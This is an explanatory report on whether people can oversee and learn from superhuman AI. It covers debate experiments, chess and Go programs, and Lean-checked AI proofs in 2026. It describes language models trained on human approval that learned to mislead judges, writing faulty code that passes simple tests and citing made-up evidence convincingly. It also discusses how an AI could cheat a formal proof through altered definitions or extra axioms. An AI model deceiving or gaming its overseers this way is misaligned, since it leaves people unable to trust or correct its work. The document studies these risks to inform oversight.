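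No people took part in these games, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. The general ability ratings came from a website where people vote for the answer they prefer, which measures competence only roughly. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable. The more useful lesson is that an overseer's chances of success depend heavily on the task, so success at one kind of oversight is weak evidence of success at another.

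### When an AI learns to convince its judges

Developers have commonly trained language models on human approval, which can reward an answer for looking right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after this training. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage they could read, or ten minutes to judge a program. The training barely improved the models' work, but people approved of it more often. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programming task, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

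The judges spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazier. That model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tended to try. Its code was also harder to read, so people depended more on those tests. On the reading task, the trained models cited made-up evidence more convincingly, and judges marked more wrong answers as certainly correct. The models misled people far less often when the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, but an overseer of superhuman AI may not know which answers are correct.

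Today's models can be persuasive without special training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AIs with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations with people about British policies. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. They shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AIs shifted it by 4.6 points more. The AIs also increased people's donations to charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

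Most of the AIs' advantage seems to have come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. Listeners could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The correlation between the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate and how much the listener felt the speaker had lied or made things up was only 0.05.

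The listeners in these conversations rated their agreement with policies, on which reasonable people differ, and weren't looking for errors or deception, so a careful overseer might be harder to persuade. But a judge who can't follow an argument has to rely on surface features, such as how many points it makes and how confident it sounds, and an AI can supply these without being right. The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this is little help to an overseer who has to decide right after the conversation.

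An opponent may cancel out some of this advantage, as the trials by Khan and colleagues suggest, but only if it can point to something the judge can check. If it can't, the judge just hears a second fluent speaker. The word limits in these trials may also have made debate look safer than it would be in practice. Khan and colleagues allowed debaters 150 words per argument and Carro and colleagues 100, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' unrestricted AIs averaged 294 words per reply. Overseers could adopt such limits, but they would also make it harder for an honest AI to explain a difficult idea.

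### Missing information and missing concepts

In all these experiments with people, the judges lacked something that somebody could in principle have given them, which is different from being cognitively closed to the answer. Khan and colleagues withheld a science-fiction story, Wen and colleagues restricted the time, and in the other trials the judges mostly didn't know the subject or overlooked a mistake. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because of specialised content and didn't require long chains of reasoning.

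The successes are only limited evidence about closure. A judge who hasn't read the story can get the missing fact from one verified quotation, and already has the concepts to understand it. A quotation can't supply a missing concept in the same way, because the judge could read a true sentence about the concept and still not know what the sentence implied. The failures aren't evidence of closure, since people who miss a bug after ten minutes might find it after a day.

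*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) uses AI to generate research ideas that are coherent but "cognitively unavailable", meaning that researchers are unlikely to think of them. Fifty people with graduate training or doctorates compared reports on such ideas and on others. They often disagreed about which was better, but they could read the reports and form an opinion. Ideas like these are much easier to oversee than ideas researchers could never understand.

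A trial of closure itself would have to remove the other gaps first. One way to do it would be as follows.

1. Choose questions that people understand and can eventually settle by measurement, such as which of two new materials will conduct electricity better. The AI should answer them well by using some feature of the data for which people have no concept.
2. Give the judges all the data the AI has, along with software and as much time as they want, and keep only the questions they still can't answer.
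3. Assign judges at random to see a debate, to take lessons in the new concept, or to see only the AI's answer and its past record.
4. Test everyone on new cases, including plenty where the AI is wrong, and compare their verdicts with the measurements.

If judges who saw a debate did better than those who saw only the record, debate would have helped them judge an answer that they couldn't have reached with more information or time. If people could answer new questions themselves after the lessons, they were never closed to the concept. If the lessons failed, a better teacher might still succeed, so such an experiment could refute a claim of closure but never fully confirm one.

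Researchers could approximate cognitive closure more closely by using a small language model as the judge. They would train it on a very large number of explained examples of a concept, then check that it still did no better than chance on new examples while a larger model with the same training succeeded. Larger models would then debate questions about that concept for the small model to judge. This would test whether debate can ever work when teaching hasn't closed the gap between judge and debaters, though Carro and colleagues' results give reason not to assume that people would respond in the same way.

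McGinn's example of someone blind from birth suggests a version with human judges. Two sighted debaters could argue before a judge blind from birth about which of two unfamiliar paints looks more like a third. The judge could question both debaters but use no instruments, and the experimenters could get the right answers from other sighted people. No explanation would give the judge the experience of seeing the paints, but the judge might still catch the dishonest debater in a contradiction.

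## Experiments on people learning from superhuman chess and Go programs

Chess and Go are the closest thing to a direct test of whether people can learn ideas from an AI that no human already knows. Programs have played both games better than any human for years. The rules are fixed, and researchers can score any move by using a strong program to estimate how much the move changes the player's chances of winning.

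In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. Experts now regard it as exceptionally strong, but admiring a move is different from learning the idea behind it, which would let a player find similar moves in new positions.

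In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They published a later version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

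### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, reports that many human chess concepts can be found in AlphaZero's network, although it was not trained on human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". But failing to detect a human concept in a layer doesn't show that the layer contains anything people couldn't learn.

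At each layer, AlphaZero's network represents a chess position as a list of up to 16,384 numbers. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a set of weights on these numbers, which gives every position a score for how strongly the concept is present. They found concepts in three steps.

1. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other.
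2. They had AlphaZero search ahead, and compared the line of play it chose with lines that it had considered and rated lower.
3. They looked for weights, as few as possible, that gave the positions in the chosen line higher scores than the positions in the worse lines.

Suppose the list had only three numbers, and a position in the chosen line was (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) while its counterpart in a worse line was (0.3, 0.2, 0.6). The weights (1, 0, 0) would work, since they score the first position at 0.9 and the second at 0.3. In symbols, the method makes |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible while keeping

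v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for every pair of positions. Here v is the list of weights, z⁺ and z⁻ are the lists of numbers for the two positions, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed.

### What the filters removed

Many of the concepts this produces are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters before any grandmaster saw them.

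The filter for teachability used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest version that agreed with the fully trained AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained this student on some positions that used the concept and tested it on others. Students learned faster from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. Fifty rounds of training on a small set of examples improved their play on a concept as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training would have.

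To filter for novelty, Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This is a reasonable test of whether an idea is missing from human play, though a grandmaster might know an idea and choose not to use it.

The first filter discarded 97.6% of the concepts, and the second discarded 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000. No person took part at this stage, and Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6% figure to their rule for choosing the student, so it does not show that people could never learn that share of what AlphaZero knows.

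Still, the filter greatly limits what the experiment can show about closure. It was designed to remove any concepts that can't be taught, so even perfect scores from the grandmasters wouldn't have shown that people can learn all of AlphaZero's concepts. Passing the filter also doesn't show that people can learn a concept, because the student was an earlier version of its teacher and might easily learn something that no person could. Schut and colleagues accept in the preprint that AIs and people may differ in what they can learn, and that some concepts may be intrinsically hard for people.

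### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to find the best move in each puzzle unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without verbal explanations or labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. According to the preprint, a correct move found by wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

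| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With eight concepts up and two down, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, but much less certain than they suggest. They call the study a proof of concept.

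It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Someone who has just studied a dozen strange moves may start looking for strange moves in general, and that alone could raise their score. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with grandmasters, who already search for non-obvious ideas. They could have tested this by showing other grandmasters a random selection of AlphaZero's moves, as they did with the AI students, but very few people play at this level. With only four puzzles per concept, they also can't tell whether the five concepts that showed no gain were too hard for people or just had harder puzzles the second time.

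One puzzle illustrates the kind of concept AlphaZero had learned. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. A few moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. It works here because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed. Without the pawn advance, the trade would leave White losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

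A keen amateur could follow that explanation, though few would have found the plan. Chess players already know each of its parts (the provoked weakness, the sacrifice and the exposed king). Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human principles. So the grandmasters seem to have lacked knowledge they could learn, rather than the capacity to understand it. But Schut and colleagues can't say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common, so the grandmasters may have gained an intuition for it that nobody can put into words.

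*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more specific test. A person would discuss a superhuman chess concept with the AI, which could offer examples and quizzes, and then predict whether the concept was present in new positions. Players can sometimes find a good move by ordinary calculation, but that wouldn't help them identify the concept. They could still pass the test without knowing why the concept was useful.

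### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

The chess experiment was small and short, but in Go a whole profession has been studying with superhuman programs since about 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, picked its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two alternatives. The professional's move scores 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the professional's gives 52%, the score is 100 − (55 − 52) = 97.

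The quality of moves hardly changed from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Moves that followed known play improved by an average of about 0.6 percentage points of winning chances. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so over those moves a player gives away roughly 18 fewer percentage points in total.

Shin and colleagues also identified the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in their records. They measured novelty as 60 minus that move's number, so a game that first departed at move 10 scores 50. After AlphaGo, professionals played new moves earlier. These moves also improved by about 1.1 points, more than other moves did. Before AlphaGo, a new move was on average 0.6 points worse than a familiar one, and afterwards it was only 0.1 points worse.

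A natural experiment suggests that AI, rather than some other change in 2016, was responsible for the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes an earlier study by Shin and colleagues of Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs. These soldiers didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The comparison is imperfect because soldiers may also have had less time to practise. The same review reports an analysis by Choi and colleagues in which moves improved by over half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release in 2017. The improvement levelled off at two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

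Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a much smaller effect. He studied 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024 and concluded that AI disrupted their openings only modestly and briefly. But his analysis concentrates on the first two moves of each game. Players can open as before and still play the next fifty moves better, so his result doesn't conflict with the improvement Shin and colleagues measured.

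### Copying moves and understanding them

Go players copied one another's moves long before they could copy those of machines. Beheim describes a reply in one opening that was popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, called it poor, and it soon vanished from professional play. Many who dropped it presumably relied on his judgement. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that something similar has happened with AI, because professionals' moves have matched those of superhuman programs much more often since 2017.

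Shin and colleagues looked for signs that players had done more than memorise. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line improved too. Finally, the rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the older records, so that a move borrowed from those games would no longer count as new.

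These tests show fairly convincingly that players did not just recite sequences. The test that removes matching moves is the weakest, because a move that KataGo ranks second may be one the player memorised from a different program. But players could pass all the tests without much understanding. Someone who has seen thousands of AI games may recognise that a certain shape is good and use it in positions nobody has played before, without being able to say why.

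A study from October 2026 suggests that people can also adopt an AI's style without being able to handle the resulting positions. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measure how much the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They have KataGo predict who will own each point at the end of the game, add a stone at random, and see which groups of stones and disputed areas are affected together. They call the overall strength of these links "tension". When tension is high, a move in one place can change the outcome of several fights elsewhere.

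Professionals since 2016 have kept tension higher than their predecessors did, which brings them closer to AI programs. Beginners' games have the most tension, because beginners start fights everywhere. Tension falls as amateurs improve, so better play in general doesn't explain the change among professionals. The rise began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation either.

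In evenly balanced games, professionals make more mistakes as unresolved fights pile up, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues think limited working memory is probably why people still settle fights earlier than programs do, though they didn't test any player's memory. If they are right, part of the gap between people and programs doesn't come from missing concepts. A professional may understand why it is good to leave five fights open and still lose track of them. Similarly, an overseer could approve the first step of an AI's plan for good reasons and then be unable to manage what follows without the AI.

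### How far the results apply outside games

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that people could learn faster now that models can explain their moves in English. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero saw only its moves, so explanations might have helped them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a study outside games, is less encouraging. People worked on electrical circuits to learn a strategy for choosing the most informative examples, and then took tests in two other domains with a related structure. Some learned alone, some had explanations written by a language model, and some had short explanations by experts. The AI's explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy, and measures of their quality did not reliably predict how much people learned. Human experts could already explain this ordinary strategy, and explaining a new concept is presumably harder.

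Games also make it unusually easy to tell whether a lesson is sound. Shin and colleagues used KataGo to evaluate the professionals' moves, so players who had picked up one of its mistakes would have got credit for it. KataGo does make mistakes, and in 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, repeatedly beat it with a trick that another AI had discovered by playing against it. Go players can find such errors because every game ends with a winner, but a doctor who learned a mistaken idea from an AI might see no clear sign of it for years.

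The grandmasters also had no reason to suspect AlphaZero of misleading them. They studied the moves it rated best, and it had not been trained to win their approval. Wen and colleagues found that language models trained on human approval became better at getting people to accept wrong answers. An overseer has to consider that a strange move may be a mistake or a trap, which the grandmasters were not asked to judge. Their task was harder in another way, because they had to produce the right move, whereas an overseer only has to check one.

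Researchers could directly test how well people check a superhuman program's moves. They could show grandmasters some of AlphaZero's surprising moves mixed with equally surprising bad ones, and ask which to trust. Half the grandmasters would first study the relevant AlphaZero concepts, and the other half would study unrelated AlphaZero moves for the same amount of time. If the first group were better at telling the good moves from the bad, that would show that learning an AI's concepts helps people catch its errors.

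Even that would leave out the hardest case for oversight. A chess player always understands the claim that White is winning, even when the reasons are obscure, and can test it by playing on. Mathematics also has fixed rules, and mathematicians have begun to learn from AI-written proofs, but a theorem can itself be about an unfamiliar concept. Most other fields have no fixed rules or final score, and an AI's concepts might appear in its conclusions as well as its reasoning.

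## Proofs written by AI in 2026: checked, but how far understood

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, but no paper. Within a day other mathematicians had confirmed that the proof was correct, although none of them had read it. This made Tao's question about verified proofs that nobody understands a practical one.

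The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any number x. For x = 1,000,000 it gives about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which here is 1,000. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as the claim that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on a single line. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised version, which implies similar limits on the error for primes of a particular kind, such as those that end in 7.

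According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), Alpöge credited Claude with the decisive choice in the argument he released and wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. His note outlines the main ideas, but an expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

### How Lean checks a proof

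A very small theorem shows what Lean does. It defines the addition of whole numbers by two rules:

1. n + 0 = n
2. n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1

Suppose someone wants to prove that 0 + n = n for every n. Neither rule states this, because rule 1 only covers adding zero on the right. For n = 0, rule 1 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Now suppose that 0 + k = k for some number k. Rule 2 gives 0 + (k + 1) = (0 + k) + 1, which is k + 1. The theorem therefore holds for 0, and whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next, so it holds for all of them.

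A small program called the kernel accepts such a proof only if each step correctly applies a permitted rule. It checks this by comparing symbols, without any information about what numbers are. People and AIs rarely write out every step. They use programs called tactics, which can fill in hundreds of routine steps at once. A faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks the steps the tactic produces.

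For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether Claude was confused or even dishonest when it wrote the 17 million lines. Anyone can check a number's factors without trusting the method that found them, and the kernel makes the same kind of check possible for a proof of any theorem that can be stated formally. Unlike an interactive proof, this check isn't probabilistic, but a computer has to go through the whole proof.

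### What people still have to check

The kernel's approval means only that a formal statement follows from certain axioms. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained what else to ask in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. He set out four questions:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians think it means?
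2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but the first needs people. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are whole numbers and n is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a whole number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. An overseer should worry more about a statement that is true but isn't the one intended. If the conditions mistakenly required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the "theorem" would have a valid one-line proof.

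A valid proof can also establish less than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Lean code came with 290 of the theorems. In about 38 of these cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader told that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

Definitions are harder to check than statements, because there can be so many of them. Axiom, a company whose AI proves theorems, recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. This is reasonable if the risk is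 an accidental slip, which would probably make such a precise catalogue false, but much less reassuring if an AI might have adjusted a definition to make its task easier.

The Riemann hypothesis was a much safer case, since people had written its formal statement years earlier for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. But the zeta function has no value at 1, and Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so Lean's zeta function had a value there that nobody had chosen. If that value had been zero, the formal version of the hypothesis would have been trivially false. Fukui reports that two mathematicians worked out the value, about −0.98, and that the statement now excludes the point anyway. He calls the people who wrote and vetted this statement the effective referees of Alpöge's theorem. That job required them to understand the zeta function, but not to follow any proof.

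The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib announced on November 21 that the proof had passed all four of Buzzard's tests. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code, and that two independent tools had confirmed it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, had also accepted the proof. Using several checkers mattered because Lean had earlier turned out to have a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

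An AI could also cheat by adding the conclusion, or something close to it, as an extra axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found only the three standard ones. Two concern when things count as equal, and the third lets a proof pick an object from any nonempty collection. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the same result from a separate check at MIT.

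*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) addresses an objection by J. L. Nielsen, who called the proof invalid because some of its intermediate conditions hold trivially. But a trivial condition in the middle of a proof does not invalidate it. A step that established only that every number equals itself would be useless, but everything the kernel accepted would still follow from the axioms. A trivial condition would be fatal in the final statement or in the definitions behind it, and those come from Mathlib.

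The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that the proof is correct. This is strictly true, but it is also true of long proofs that people write and referee. Fukui, a psychiatrist, recalls that the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma in one of his own important papers years after publishing it. Fukui found a gap in his own 60-page argument about magic squares by trying to put it into Lean. The argument assumed that certain polynomials never take square values because they are not squares of polynomials. That inference fails for t² + 1, which is not the square of a polynomial but equals 1, a square, at t = 0.

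Experts could read a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis but could not yet say whether it worked, whereas they could rely on Alpöge's before anyone had followed it. Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford University, had written the rival proof without AI. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post that draws on an article in Scientific American, puts it at 940 pages and reports that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reviewing the manuscript for months and that it was still "undergoing major revision". According to IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, several mathematicians had found problems in it with the help of AI models.

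### From 60,000 pages to 700

Alpöge said that a written version of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Reading it at ten pages a day would take more than 16 years. Alpöge added that most of it was probably unnecessary.

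He was right. On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, released a new Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this could remove only about 8%, so Sernau's team had to rewrite the proof. The volunteers found that the final argument took up 6.6% of the original. The rest built the tools it needed, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean.

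The rewrite also let more people check the proof themselves instead of relying on whoever owns a powerful enough machine. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new version takes an hour or two on an ordinary one. When Anthropic asked Buzzard earlier in the year to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a much larger one from the company.

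Jay estimates that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 written pages, but this assumes that the original would have filled 250,000. With the true figure of 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) sets out the whole argument in about 700 pages, which is between the two estimates. Reading it at ten pages a day would take ten weeks. The paper relies on published mathematics and does not refer to the Lean code.

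The outline is fairly easy to follow. If the zeta function had a zero off the line, a certain weighted sum over the primes would keep rising well above the level the hypothesis allows. To rule this out, Liu establishes a lower and an upper bound on the size of a very large determinant, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. The upper bound falls as the prime sum rises. If the sum rose too high, the upper bound would be less than the lower bound, which is impossible.

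Liu spends about seven pages getting from this result to the zeros and nearly all the rest of the paper on the floor and the ceiling. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, also places the difficulty in one estimate. Part of that estimate comes from repeating an operation called a theta lift, which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Number theorists have used theta lifts for decades, but Claude's suggestion to chain together about √x of them was a surprise.

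Shorter accounts mostly leave out the hard part. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI models, but it reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* and says that it doesn't include the main arithmetic bound. A reader could finish either one without learning why the estimate is true.

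It is unclear from Liu's paper how much any person now understands, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models helped with the drafting, reasoning and checking. Liu thanks a colleague for pointing out an error, so presumably somebody else has read at least part of the paper closely. Three days after the Lean and Mathlib organisations certified the proof, the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed an open collaboration, partly to produce a version that people can read.

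### Two results from computer science

Some researchers understood another AI proof before most of their colleagues had heard of it. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero, as 3, 5 and −8 do. A simple method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could have an exponent noticeably below 2. They had made a similar assumption, with exponent 3, about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places in a network. An internal Anthropic model refuted both assumptions. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, then simplified and strengthened the model's proof, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

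The improvement is useless in practice. For a list of a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than *n*², and any real program would probably lose more than that to overhead. So nobody could have confirmed the result by timing the new method against the old one. The result matters because computer scientists had shown that many other problems have no fast solution if 3SUM has none. That reasoning no longer supports the conclusion that those problems have no fast solution.

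Alman and Vassilevska Williams could have verified the proof just by following each step, but to strengthen it they also had to see which steps were wasteful and what would still work if they changed them. That is much better evidence of understanding than a statement that they found the proof convincing. It also helped that two leading experts on exactly these problems worked on the proof before its release. The Riemann proof, by contrast, draws on so many areas of number theory that perhaps no one knows them all well.

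On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which computer scientists had been trying to prove since the late 1970s. The result concerns the permanent, the number that Lund and colleagues' protocol verifies. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them, the permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, both are sums of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A standard shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found one for the permanent. The proofs show that no such shortcut exists for large tables, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

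The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Aaronson notes in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), that both proofs come with Lean versions. Nobody can try every possible way of calculating a permanent, and a proof is the only convincing evidence that something is impossible. A reliable checker is therefore very useful even before anyone has understood the argument.

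### Length, poor exposition or closure

None of these cases shows that people are cognitively closed to anything. The Lean code for the Riemann proof became far shorter within five days, and Liu then wrote the argument out in terms number theorists already use. Better writing wouldn't have helped if people were closed to the idea behind the proof. The original was hard to read mainly because it was enormous and Claude had written it for a computer. Like the chess ideas the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, the argument seems to combine familiar parts in a way nobody had thought of.

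More generally, closure is unlikely to show up in Lean because every concept in a Lean proof is explicitly defined in terms of simpler ones, which lead back to a few basic notions that people chose. However strange an AI's concept is, a mathematician can trace it back through these definitions. A definition might be too long for anyone to keep in mind, but that is a limit of memory. In Boudry and colleagues' terms, people always have representational access to what a Lean proof is about. They might still permanently lack imaginative understanding, and be able to confirm every step without ever seeing why anyone would take it.

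Mathematicians can demand definitions because a Lean proof won't compile without them. This is a special feature of formal mathematics, so it offers little reassurance about an AI that forecasts the stock market from a table of unlabelled numbers. No such rule forces an AI to define what it relies on when it picks a share or a drug.

If people could use the Riemann proof's method on a new problem, that would be a sign that they understood it. Fukui thinks methods "only travel through minds", so somebody has to understand why the chain of theta lifts works before anyone can apply it elsewhere. On November 29 Liu and Axiom separately released proofs for a further family of functions. Liu reports that the two proofs use the same basic strategy but differ substantially in how they carry it out. If people had done this unaided, it would be strong evidence that they understood the method. But Axiom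 develops AI that does mathematics, and Liu used AI models to write up the earlier proof. Part of the method may have passed from one AI to another, which would count against Fukui's claim.

It is also far too early to judge, since by early December number theorists had been able to study this argument for only about two weeks. If experts in fifty years could still only confirm the steps, a limit on imaginative understanding would start to look plausible. For now, the argument's length and exposition are a simpler explanation of why it is hard to understand.

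### Whether a proof that nobody has surveyed gives knowledge

Philosophers have argued about unreadable proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to more than a thousand arrangements of regions, which a computer checked. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then a proof had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through it from beginning to end. Part of the new proof depended on a computer run, which Tymoczko regarded as a kind of experiment, so he thought mathematicians knew the theorem partly as they know facts about the physical world.

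Tymoczko illustrates this with a story about Martian mathematicians and a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way and earns everyone's confidence. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long to show anyone, and his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thinks that an appeal to a computer has the same form, though people may have better evidence that the computer is reliable.

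Claude is much closer to Simon than Appel and Haken's computer was, because it finds arguments that nobody else would have found. Yet mathematicians did not accept the Riemann hypothesis on Claude's authority. They relied on the kernel, which checks every proof in the same way, is small enough for people to inspect, and gives the same results as checkers that other people wrote independently. Tymoczko is right that this evidence is partly empirical, since a computer can malfunction. But evidence from a mathematician who spends a year checking a long proof is partly empirical too, since people misread and misremember.

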